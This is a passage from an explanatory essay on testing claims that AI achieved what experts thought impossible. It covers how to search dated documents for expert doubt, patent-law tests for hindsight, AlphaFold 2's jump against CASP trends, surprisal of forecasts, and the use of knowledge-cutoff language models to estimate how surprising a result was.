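Documents written before the result avoid both problems, but a searcher can reintroduce the problems by choosing which documents to quote. The searcher can reduce that risk by making several decisions before the search begins.

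The most important requirement is an exact definition of the achievement, including the task, the accuracy, the test and the help the machine had. If the definition is vague, a searcher can interpret it to match any doubt they find. "AI beat the weather forecast" could mean many things, but "GraphCast had smaller average errors than ECMWF's most detailed single forecast on most of the quantities tested for 2018" is specific enough to compare with what Dueben and Bauer wrote in 2018.

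The searcher also needs a cut-off date, after which a statement no longer counts as made in advance. The date a statement was written matters more than the date it was published, which may be months later. The cut-off should be earlier for people who learned of the result before the public did. CASP's assessors were discussing AlphaFold 2's models in August 2020, so anything they wrote that autumn is too late, even though the public didn't hear of the result until 30 November. It is also useful to set an earliest date, since a doubt from 1970 may concern only the computers of that time.

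Someone then has to decide who counts as an expert. For proteins, a reasonable rule would be to count anyone who had published on structure prediction or taken part in CASP. Machine learning specialists belong on a separate list, because they may know more about the method and less about the task. It is better to count people than quotations, because counting quotations would overstate the number of sceptics if one of them gave many interviews.

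Each kind of document has its own slant:

- **Review articles** describe the state of a field carefully, but their authors often stress how much remains to be done.
- **Grant calls** show what funders wanted and were willing to pay for. A call for proposals on a problem is evidence that somebody thought it could be solved.
- **Textbooks** show what teachers treated as settled, often several years late.
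- **Interviews** contain the boldest predictions, but a journalist chose the speaker and the quotation.

Plans and budgets are also useful evidence because they commit people to a course of action. ECMWF's 2021 roadmap and Buzzard's five-year grant are more reliable evidence of expectations than most remarks to reporters. Search terms should be neutral, because a search for "protein folding" together with "impossible" will leave out every document that doesn't use the word "impossible".

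Anyone searching for dated doubts must record hopeful and neutral statements just as carefully. Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* explains that to find out whether two things go together, one needs to count four kinds of case: both present, both absent, and each present without the other. People tend to notice only the cases where both are present, such as a psychic's prediction followed by the event. In the history of AI, the memorable cases are doubts followed by a success. Doubts that proved right, hopes that came true and hopes that failed get less attention, but all three are needed to judge how informative an expert's doubt is.

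The next step is to classify each statement by what it rules out: every possible method, present methods, success by some date, success with available resources, or reliable use. Ideally, two people do this separately, using copies that leave out later events. They will probably know the outcome anyway, and the students Fischhoff tested could not set such knowledge aside. Disagreements between the two readers at least show which sentences are ambiguous.

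### Reporting the share and the silence

Most documents will say nothing about whether the achievement is possible, and leaving them out can change the result completely. Suppose a searcher reads 200 reviews by different experts. Twelve doubt that the thing can be done, 6 expect it to succeed, 22 merely call it unsolved, and 160 do not discuss the question. The same 12 doubters can then produce three headlines:

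- 12 / 18 = 67% of the experts who made a prediction
- 12 / 40 = 30% of the experts who mentioned the question
- 12 / 200 = 6% of all the experts

All three are correct, so a fair account gives the four original numbers. The search also doesn't show what the 160 silent experts thought. The true share of doubters could be anywhere from 6%, if none of them had doubts, to 86% (172 out of 200), if all of them did, and only a survey could narrow that range much.

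Finding no impossibility claims at all is informative, but less so than it may seem. If a share s of all documents contains such a claim, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes none is

(1 − s)ⁿ

If a share s of all documents say the achievement is impossible, the chance that a random sample of n documents includes none of them is (1 − s)^n, which is about 5% when s is 3/n. So if a random sample of 60 documents contains no such claim, it is unlikely that more than about 5% of all documents contain one. This limits how many experts wrote that the achievement was impossible, but more may have thought so.

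### What patent courts ask

Judges face a similar question in American patent cases, because an invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious, at the time, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. By the time a court hears the case, the invention is familiar and may look obvious.

In Graham v. John Deere, decided in February 1966, the US Supreme Court set out how courts should judge whether an invention was obvious. A court should establish what was already known, how the invention differs from it, and what an ordinary practitioner could do. It may then consider indirect signs, such as commercial success, a long-felt but unmet need, and others' failed attempts. The Court noted that these signs can help guard against hindsight.

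Such evidence did not save the patents before the Court. Graham had patented a clamp that let a plough's shank flex when it hit a rock, and the Court found the design obvious. In a companion case about a sprayer for insecticide bottles, the patent's owner pointed to a long-felt need and others' failed attempts. The Court replied that failures from before an earlier patent were irrelevant, because that patent had made the key idea available.

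Decades of failed attempts on the Navier–Stokes problem show that it was hard for people with the tools they had, but not what anyone expected of 10,000 AI agents that could build on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method.

United States v. Adams, decided the same day, concerned a battery that Bert Adams had built from magnesium and cuprous chloride. A user could store it dry and start it by adding water. When Adams showed it to the Army early in the Second World War, Signal Corps scientists did not believe it would work. In December 1942 George Vinal, a battery expert at the National Bureau of Standards, still found the data unconvincing. The Army changed its mind in 1943 and began to use the battery. When Adams later sued for payment, the government argued that his patent was invalid because the battery only combined known materials in an obvious way. The Court upheld the patent, partly because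 noted experts had not believed the invention would work and several of them had later recognised its importance.

This is unusually good evidence of doubt, with named experts, a date and a particular device. But Adams had already built the battery, so the experts were judging whether to believe him, not predicting years earlier that nobody could make one. Similarly, Nick Grishin suspected in 2020 that CASP's anonymous entrant might have cheated. His suspicion shows that the result surprised an expert, but not that he had thought it impossible.

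Of the three signs, only expert scepticism is direct evidence of what people expected. The failure of others shows that the problem was difficult, and a long-felt need shows that people wanted a solution. If many groups keep trying, as nearly 100 did in each recent round of CASP, they presumably think progress is possible, so persistent failure can even be evidence that not everyone has given up.

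Patent law also has a much less demanding standard, since an invention can be far from obvious even if no one ever thought it impossible. The test is whether the invention would have been obvious to an imaginary practitioner of ordinary skill, whereas claims about AI usually appeal to leading experts. Courts have one advantage over historians of technology, which is that the patent's owner looks for sceptics while the opponent looks for people who expected the invention. When a company makes a claim in a press release, no opposing party is there to look for contrary evidence.

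### Machine, people or both?

An achievement disproves a claim that machine learning could not do it only if machine learning did the work, so it matters which parts machine learning did. A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard this can be to settle.

On 23 September Anthropic announced that it had opened a molecular biology laboratory that year and that its AI agents had made their first discovery there. The agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, which human scientists test in experiments. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), about the gap between such announcements and how science works, 950 agents searched collections of DNA sequences for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

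Some biologists objected. One wrote that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggeration. By contrast, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) called the work a major advance because the AI had done it mostly on its own. It also reported that Anthropic's experts did not know what the enzyme system does.

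Both sides may be right about different parts of the work, as the table suggests.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Collecting the DNA sequences | Biologists, over many years |
| Setting the agents to work on the database | Anthropic's researchers |
| Searching and picking out the pattern | AI agents |
| Testing in the laboratory | Human scientists |
| Finding out what the system does | Nobody yet |

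If the old doubt was that a machine could not pick a promising pattern out of a huge database without step-by-step guidance, this result counts against it, provided the pattern really is new. The result does not yet show whether a machine can discover a useful biological tool, which may have been the doubt instead. The word "discovery" covers both, so the two sides could argue about it while agreeing on most of what the agents had done.

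Another way to assign credit is to consider what would have happened without each contributor. Biologists could have found the pattern without AI, though perhaps years later. The agents could not have found it without the sequences biologists had collected, and they would not have looked without a prompt. By this test the result belongs to both, as most results in science belong to many people and their instruments. Unlike a microscope, though, the agents can suggest what to look at next.

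In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the US appeals court that hears patent cases held that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law. The ruling determines who may be named as an inventor on a patent application, and it would apply even if a machine had done all the work.

### The procedure applied to AlphaFold 2

The procedure can test the claim that AlphaFold 2 did what experts thought impossible, but the achievement must first be described more narrowly. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of single protein chains with a median GDT of 92.4, usually using related sequences. It did not explain how proteins fold or predict how they bind to drugs, so doubts about those tasks are not evidence for the claim.

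The word "did" is fair if it refers to the predictions, since DeepMind's staff intervened substantially on only three targets. But they had also designed the network and trained it on about 170,000 structures that other scientists had measured.

The 2020 round began in May, so the end of April is a safe cut-off. The first AlphaFold's results changed expectations in December 2018, so it makes sense to separate statements made before and after that date. The experts are people who worked on structure prediction. The table classifies the main statements they made before the cut-off.

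| Statement | Date | What it rules out or expects | After the 2020 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every arrangement would take too long (Levinthal) | 1969 | Exhaustive search | Stands |
| Finding the best fold is NP-hard (Ngo and Marks; Unger and Moult) | 1991, 1993 | A fast method for every chain, if the usual belief about such problems is right | Stands |
| Programs must mimic the folding pathway (Unger and Moult) | 1993 | Other methods | Refuted |
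| Overall shape in perhaps four years, if the pace continues (AlQuraishi) | December 2018 | Success, on a condition | Came in two years |
| Still a long way from X-ray accuracy (Kryshtafovych and colleagues) | October 2019 | Nothing, but suggests a wait | Overtaken within about a year |

None of these statements calls the achievement impossible. Ngo and Marks's report of general pessimism comes closest, but it relays other people's views and concerns algorithms with guarantees.

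The evidence is thin. Even if a dozen such documents were a random sample of what specialists had written, and none claimed impossibility, up to about 22% of specialists' writing could still have made that claim. The sample isn't random either, because most of the documents come from people who had chosen to work on structure prediction and were probably more hopeful than other biologists. Textbooks, grant reviews and interviews from before 2018 might well contain more pessimistic views.

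Venki Ramakrishnan said that the advance came decades early, but he said this after the cut-off. His remark was also about timing, so even if it is accurate, it does not show that anyone had thought the achievement impossible.

CASP's refinement contest is better evidence of doubt about methods, because it reflected a belief that atomic accuracy would require physics. The organisers explained this belief in 2021, after the result, but the contest dates from 2008, and few people would falsely claim to have been wrong.

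The record therefore supports a weaker claim: "In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted most single protein structures about as accurately as experiments measure them. It did so sooner than the few specialists who had written about timing suggested, and without the physical simulation that CASP's organisers had thought necessary." If a textbook from 2015 called such accuracy unattainable, the report could add that some experts had thought it impossible. It could say this of experts in general only if the same view appeared in a large share of the documents.

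## How can the surprise of a result be measured?

Old documents can show that an expert doubted a result, but seldom how strongly, because a phrase such as "a long way off" doesn't translate into a probability. Measuring how surprising a result was requires a numerical estimate based only on what was known before it. That estimate can come from people's recorded forecasts, from the past trend of a score, or from a language model trained only on text from before the result.

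### Asking scientists before the study

Scientists often judge a finding by how surprising it is, but usually after they already know it. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) observed that science has no systematic way to record what people believed before a study, and proposed routinely collecting predictions of research results.

Readers could then compare a result with what specialists had predicted. Journals might also become fairer to null results, which are findings of no effect. A null result can look uninteresting, but it is surprising if most specialists had predicted a large effect. For example, seven deep-learning models failed to beat a simple sum at predicting gene activity. If people who build such models had made predictions beforehand, those predictions would have shown how unexpected the result was.

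Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* explains how the prediction platform works. Researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and other people, mostly professors and graduate students, predict the results. The researchers can read the predictions before or after their data arrive. If they read them before, and the forecasters are very uncertain about some point, it may be worth making sure the study measures it. In The Conversation's *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice*, Vivalt added that the predictions could improve the advice scientists give.

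A recorded probability makes it possible to calculate surprisal, which is

s = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The unit is the bit. An event with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, the same as a coin landing heads, and each further halving of the probability adds a bit. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave 2.3% to an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. The medal was therefore a surprise of 5.4 bits to the superforecasters and 3.5 bits to the experts. The first figure lies between five and six heads in a row.

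Surprisal separates small probabilities much better than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 2.3% and 0.05% get nearly equal Brier scores, 0.955 and 0.999, but their surprisals are 5.4 and 11.0 bits. A forecast of zero would have infinite surprisal. Taken literally, calling an event impossible means giving it a probability of zero, and hardly any expert's written doubts go that far.

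### What a single surprise can prove

Even well-calibrated forecasters must expect a surprise of 5.4 bits now and then, because about 2.3% of the events to which they give 2.3% do happen. Over 100 independent questions of this kind, the chance of at least one such surprise is

1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

The worst forecast in a long tournament will probably look badly wrong, even if every probability was right. Three surprises in only ten such questions would be much stronger evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 700 tries.

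When outcomes share a cause, their joint surprise is also smaller than the sum of their surprisals, because surprisals add up only for independent events. The superforecasters' surprisals for the tournament's four AI outcomes total 15 bits, or one chance in about 32,000. These outcomes were not independent, so the true joint surprise was smaller, perhaps not much larger than that of the medal alone.

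Surprisal is harder to apply to scores than to yes-or-no events, because any exact score can be improbable. If someone in early 2020 had given equal probability to each of the 100 whole numbers on CASP's scale, every result would have had a probability of 1% and a surprisal of 6.6 bits, including the least remarkable one. It makes more sense to use the probability that the best median will be at least 90, with that threshold chosen before the result is known.

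Even with a good question, the surprisal describes the group of forecasters and not the result itself. If half of a panel gives an event a 1% probability and the other half gives it 30%, the average probability is 15.5%, which corresponds to 2.7 bits, but the average of the members' own surprisals is 4.2 bits. Both figures are reasonable, so a report should give the spread of the forecasts as well as the middle.

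The main weakness of this method is that researchers must collect forecasts before the result is known. Nobody can now collect the forecasts that structural biologists would have made in April 2020. A survey may also miss the most surprising results because nobody thought to ask about them.

### Measuring a jump in years

The past trend of a score is often still available when the forecasts are missing. AI Impacts used such trends to look for sudden leaps in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* divides the gain by the earlier yearly rate, which gives the number of years the gain would normally have taken, and then subtracts the years that actually passed:

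jump = (new score − last score) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last score

Suppose a technology's performance was 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counts a jump of at least 10 years as substantial and one of at least 100 as large.

CASP's scores for the hardest proteins show how much the measured surprise of a result depends on the earlier rate of progress used for comparison. The table shows the jump in 2020, calculated from rounded best scores of 20 in 1996, 40 in 2016, 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. The last three scores are from AIhub.

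| Years used for the earlier rate | Points per year | Gain by 2020 | Years of progress | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | 10 | 27, from 2018 | 2.7 | 0.7 years |
| 1996 to 2018 | 1.8 | 27, from 2018 | 15 | 13 years |
| 1996 to 2016, without the 2018 result | 1 | 47, from 2016 | 47 | 43 years |

So AlphaFold 2 was either almost exactly on trend or four decades early, depending on the baseline. The short baseline consists entirely of the first AlphaFold's improvement, so it shows that DeepMind roughly kept up its own pace. The baseline that ends in 2016 compares DeepMind with the field before DeepMind entered it. Both comparisons are valid, but they lead to different conclusions, so a writer who gives only one figure is also choosing the conclusion.

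AI Impacts' researchers switch to a faster trend only after two results in a row are far ahead of the existing one. This rule would probably favour the middle row. It is sensible, but the organisation acknowledges that it is a judgment.

CASP's official figures lead to a similar result for the short baseline. The average score of the best models of hard targets rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, a gain of 6.4 points a year. CASP's trend line for 2020 ends at about 85 for difficult targets. Going from 65.7 to 85 in two years would equal about three years of progress at the earlier rate, though an average and the end of a trend line are not quite the same measure.

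The 2018 result has the same problem. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated the gain at 1.8 times the usual one, which amounts to 3.6 years of progress in two, a jump of only 1.6 years. But he based the usual gain on the average rate from 2012 to 2016, and wrote that the curve had been basically flat for roughly ten years before that. Measured against a perfectly flat trend, any improvement would be an infinite jump, because the earlier rate is zero. He advised readers to take his figure with "a mountainful of salt", partly because the difficulty of the targets changes from one round to the next.

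Two years later, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he judged that the 2018 result, although faster, had been within the usual expectations of academic progress, and that the 2020 result was very different. The short baseline does not show this difference at all.

CASP scores also cannot exceed 100, so they cannot keep rising by a constant number of points per year. One can instead measure how quickly the distance from 100 shrinks. On the rounded figures, it fell from 60 to 40 points between 2016 and 2018, a factor of 1.5, and then to 13 points by 2020, a factor of about 3.1. At the earlier proportional rate, the second reduction would have taken about five and a half years instead of two. This method therefore puts the jump at 3.5 years, compared with 0.7 years when progress is measured in points per year, although the data and baseline are the same.

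### Big jumps and big surprises

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the measure to 38 trends and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower.

This measure can miss important advances and overstate how much a result surprised experts. AlexNet was the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped start the deep-learning boom. Its error rate was not a ten-year jump, at least compared with the two previous years of the contest. Penicillin did not cause a ten-year jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths either. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. The physicists who built the bomb were much less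 surprised than one might expect from that figure, because they had already worked out roughly how powerful it could be.

The curve assumed for past growth can matter as much as the baseline. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing along a hyperbola, which steepens faster.

A jump measures how far a result falls from a trend line that someone has drawn, not how far it falls from what people believed. The measure is useful for protein structures because CASP kept comparable scores for decades. It can also show that a claim that a result came "decades early" depends on the year in which the trend line starts. It can't be applied to the Riemann hypothesis, which has no such series of scores.

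### Testing what a model would have predicted

In principle, researchers could ask a language model with a 2019 knowledge cutoff, meaning it has seen no training text from after that year, how likely AlphaFold 2's result was. They could then treat its answer as that of an informed person in 2019. Unlike a person, the model could answer thousands of such questions without hindsight, but it may not forecast well.

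Wu, Lu and colleagues introduced a test of scientific forecasting called CUSP in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026). They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, in biology, medicine, physics, AI and other fields, and turned them into 17,429 questions for six models.

The questions about one advance, in opioid drugs, illustrate the four tasks. The first was whether a study would show by December 2025 that compounds acting on the opioid receptor in a certain way strengthen the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. The others were which of four approaches would achieve this, what concrete method could solve the problem, and when the result would appear. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered no to the first question, chose the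 wrong approach, and gave the date as November 2029, although the result had appeared in December 2025.

| Task | Result on advances after each model's cutoff |
|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 45% to 53% correct; guessing gives 50% |
| Which approach will work? | 43% to 79% correct; guessing gives 25% |
| Propose a method | 3.3 to 5.0 points out of 10 |
| When will it appear? | Typically 4 to 26 months too late |

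The models were much better at recognising a promising approach than at predicting whether it would succeed. They did worse on feasibility than a program that always answers "no", which would have been right 57% of the time. This is a serious problem for measuring surprise, because a model's "no" tells us almost nothing if it is given about as often for things that happen as for things that don't.

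But the feasibility questions may be a poor test of foresight. GPT-5.4 was only about one percentage point more accurate on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about, than on later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate on the earlier advances. So the models either failed to recall these papers or could not tell the true claims from the altered versions that Wu and colleagues made by changing a detail. In the altered opioid question, the painkilling effect did not increase. GPT-5.4 predicted that somebody would show this lack of increase, and the answer was counted as wrong.

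The late dates may partly come from the same kind of selection that biased the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament, because CUSP contains only advances that had appeared by March 2026. For example, a model might predict 2029 for each of ten advances that actually arrive one per year from 2025 to 2034. On average, its predictions are half a year too early. But a test compiled at the start of 2026 would include only the first advance, and the model's predictions would seem four years too late.

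One example avoids this problem because the models made their predictions before the result was known. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This fits the other results, but it is a single case.

Wu and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with people who received the same background documents about 100 AI advances. The people answered 73% of the feasibility questions correctly, and GPT-4o 52.5%. The true difference is probably smaller. Many of the advances were already public when the people took part, and although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, headlines they only half remembered could still have helped them. GPT-4o also had the oldest cutoff of the six models, October 2023, and all six are well behind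 the best models of December 2026.

*PreScience* (2026), from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Chicago, reports a related test based on about 100,000 papers. Models had to predict who would write AI papers together, which earlier work they would build on, what the new papers would say and how often others would cite them. The best model tested, GPT-5, averaged about 5.6 out of 10 for the similarity of its predicted abstracts to the real ones. Citation predictions were least accurate for highly cited papers.

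The institute then had models simulate a whole year of AI research, adding each month's invented papers to the literature they used for the next. A single invented paper was about as different from earlier work as a real one. But the invented papers became increasingly alike, and as a group they were less diverse and less novel than the real ones. If models predict too narrow a range of futures, results that some human specialists were already working towards will look surprising when compared with those predictions.

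### Models that have read only old books

For older achievements, researchers have to train a new model on text from the period. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. They then measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, using

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

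where P is the probability the model gives to the exact wording, and a byte is roughly one letter. A 100-letter description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ thus scores 1.2 bits per byte. The average rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar pattern with TypewriterLM, a model they trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Its surprise at events began to rise around its cutoff. A modern model's surprise stayed flat over the same events, as expected, since its training data probably covered nearly all of them.

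This kind of surprise includes surprise at the wording, so it differs from the surprisal of a forecast. A model trained only on text up to 1913 would give a low probability to any sentence containing the word "transistor", even if the event itself were easy to foresee. Wording had a strong effect when Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions of a modern common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

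A fairer test would use two sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as "the British defeated the Gurkhas" and "the Gurkhas defeated the British". Much of the surprise caused by names and style would cancel out, and the difference in total bits would show which outcome the model gave a higher probability. This works for events with a few clear outcomes, but a matching pair is harder to write for a scientific discovery.

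Other researchers have tested whether such models can make later discoveries themselves. Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a report in *Nature* on several such attempts. Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It once gave the answer that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the facts.

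These failures do little to show how surprising relativity was. A model that cannot derive a theory might still rate it as plausible when shown it. The models are also weak. The better of two conversational versions of TypewriterLM gave the right year and correct details for only 6% of the events it was asked about from before its cutoff.

### How later knowledge gets in

A model meant to exclude information from after a certain date often contains some. Levine and colleagues removed documents that looked too modern, but an earlier, smaller version of their model could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The larger version can reproduce some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text may get into the training data because libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a document, or because an old book has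 a modern introduction.

Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks to journals. The library's catalogue listed some journals under the year of their first issue, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter. As a result, the model from 1913 contained some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

They measured leaks by asking about 1,168 events from after the cutoff, and the same version of TypewriterLM showed real knowledge of 0.6% of them. That sounds negligible, but the model also showed such knowledge of only 20.3% of the events from before the cutoff. If it recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, text about roughly

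0.6 / 20.3 ≈ 3%

of later events had slipped in. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall. For any one discovery, a single leaked article might be enough to turn a surprise of 10 bits into almost none. Larger models remember more, so the same leak would do more damage in them.

An easier approach is to instruct a modern model to ignore what it learned about later years. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) includes 689 questions for testing this, and one of its prompts tells the model not to use anything from a given year onwards, even if it "feels obvious". But the later knowledge is still in the model, and a similar instruction did not work on Fischhoff's students, so a model that was never trained on the later text provides much better evidence.

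### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

According to Mowshowitz, Claude gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days a 0.05% chance and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. By the first estimate, the proof was a surprise of about 11 bits, as unlikely as a coin landing heads 11 times in a row.

One can check whether this was a sensible reflection of expert opinion. If the chance stays the same in every 40-day window, 0.05% per window means that an even chance of a proof would take about 150 years. Few people who made forecasts expected anything so slow. Metaculus pointed to around 2035, roughly nine years away, and at a constant rate an even chance within nine years implies about

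1 − 2^(−40/3285) ≈ 0.8%

for 40 days, or 6.9 bits. So Claude gave the proof about one seventeenth of the probability that a simple reading of the Metaculus forecast implies, and its upper limit of 0.5% ruled out that reading altogether. Extreme probabilities like this are hard for people as well, but the figure should not serve as a record of what mathematicians thought.

Mowshowitz reports that when Claude later reviewed its mistakes, the biggest was its failure to treat the question as evidence. People seldom ask whether a proof will appear within 40 days unless they have heard something. If they are 20 times as likely to ask when a proof is about to appear, the question raises the odds by a factor of 20, and a chance of 0.8% becomes about 14%. A question can therefore reveal later knowledge to a forecaster whose training text contains none. The same problem arises when someone writes questions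 for an old model after the event, because the choice of subject is a hint. Mixing in equally specific questions about things that never happened would help.

### Is a model's doubt an expert's doubt?

Experts wrote only a small part of the text that a language model learns from. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text consists of books from Harvard's library, while papers from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, make up 0.13%. When such a model gives a discovery in physics a low probability, that may reflect novels and sermons as easily as the views of physicists.

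The text also spans a long period. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when asked who the US president is, the model with a 1930 cutoff sometimes names Herbert Hoover and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. It describes the model as a "free-floating index" of ideas from the 19th and early 20th centuries. A specialist in 1930 would have known which of those ideas were out of date.

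Wu and colleagues tested six recent models on feasibility questions. Two tended to answer yes, three tended to answer no, and only DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced. All six were overconfident. If one model rates a discovery as likely and another with a similar cutoff rates it as unlikely, the difference reflects how companies trained the models more than what scientists believed.

Researchers could check a model's estimates of surprise against recorded forecasts. They could put the questions from the 2022 tournament to a model whose training text ends in mid-2022 and compare its probabilities with those of the superforecasters and domain experts. If they agreed closely on many questions, it would be reasonable to use the model for other questions from that time. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, made mainly for financial research, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000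 to 2024. The largest has only 4 billion parameters, so it may be too weak, but larger versions could eventually be used to estimate how surprising AlphaFold 2 would have been in 2019. Until a model passes such a comparison, the surprise it assigns to a result is evidence about the model rather than about what experts expected.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
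| Forecasts collected in advance | A precise question and recorded probabilities from before the result | How unlikely a particular group thought the result was | Nobody can collect them afterwards |
| Jump against the past trend | Comparable scores over many years | How many years early the result came | The answer changes with the baseline and the shape of the curve |
| Recent model with a knowledge cutoff | A known cutoff, and questions that don't hint at the answer | What that model would have predicted | Close to guessing on whether an advance will happen |
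| Model trained only on old texts | A great deal of correctly dated text | Which outcomes fit the writing of the period | Leaked later knowledge, weak recall and a mixture of decades |
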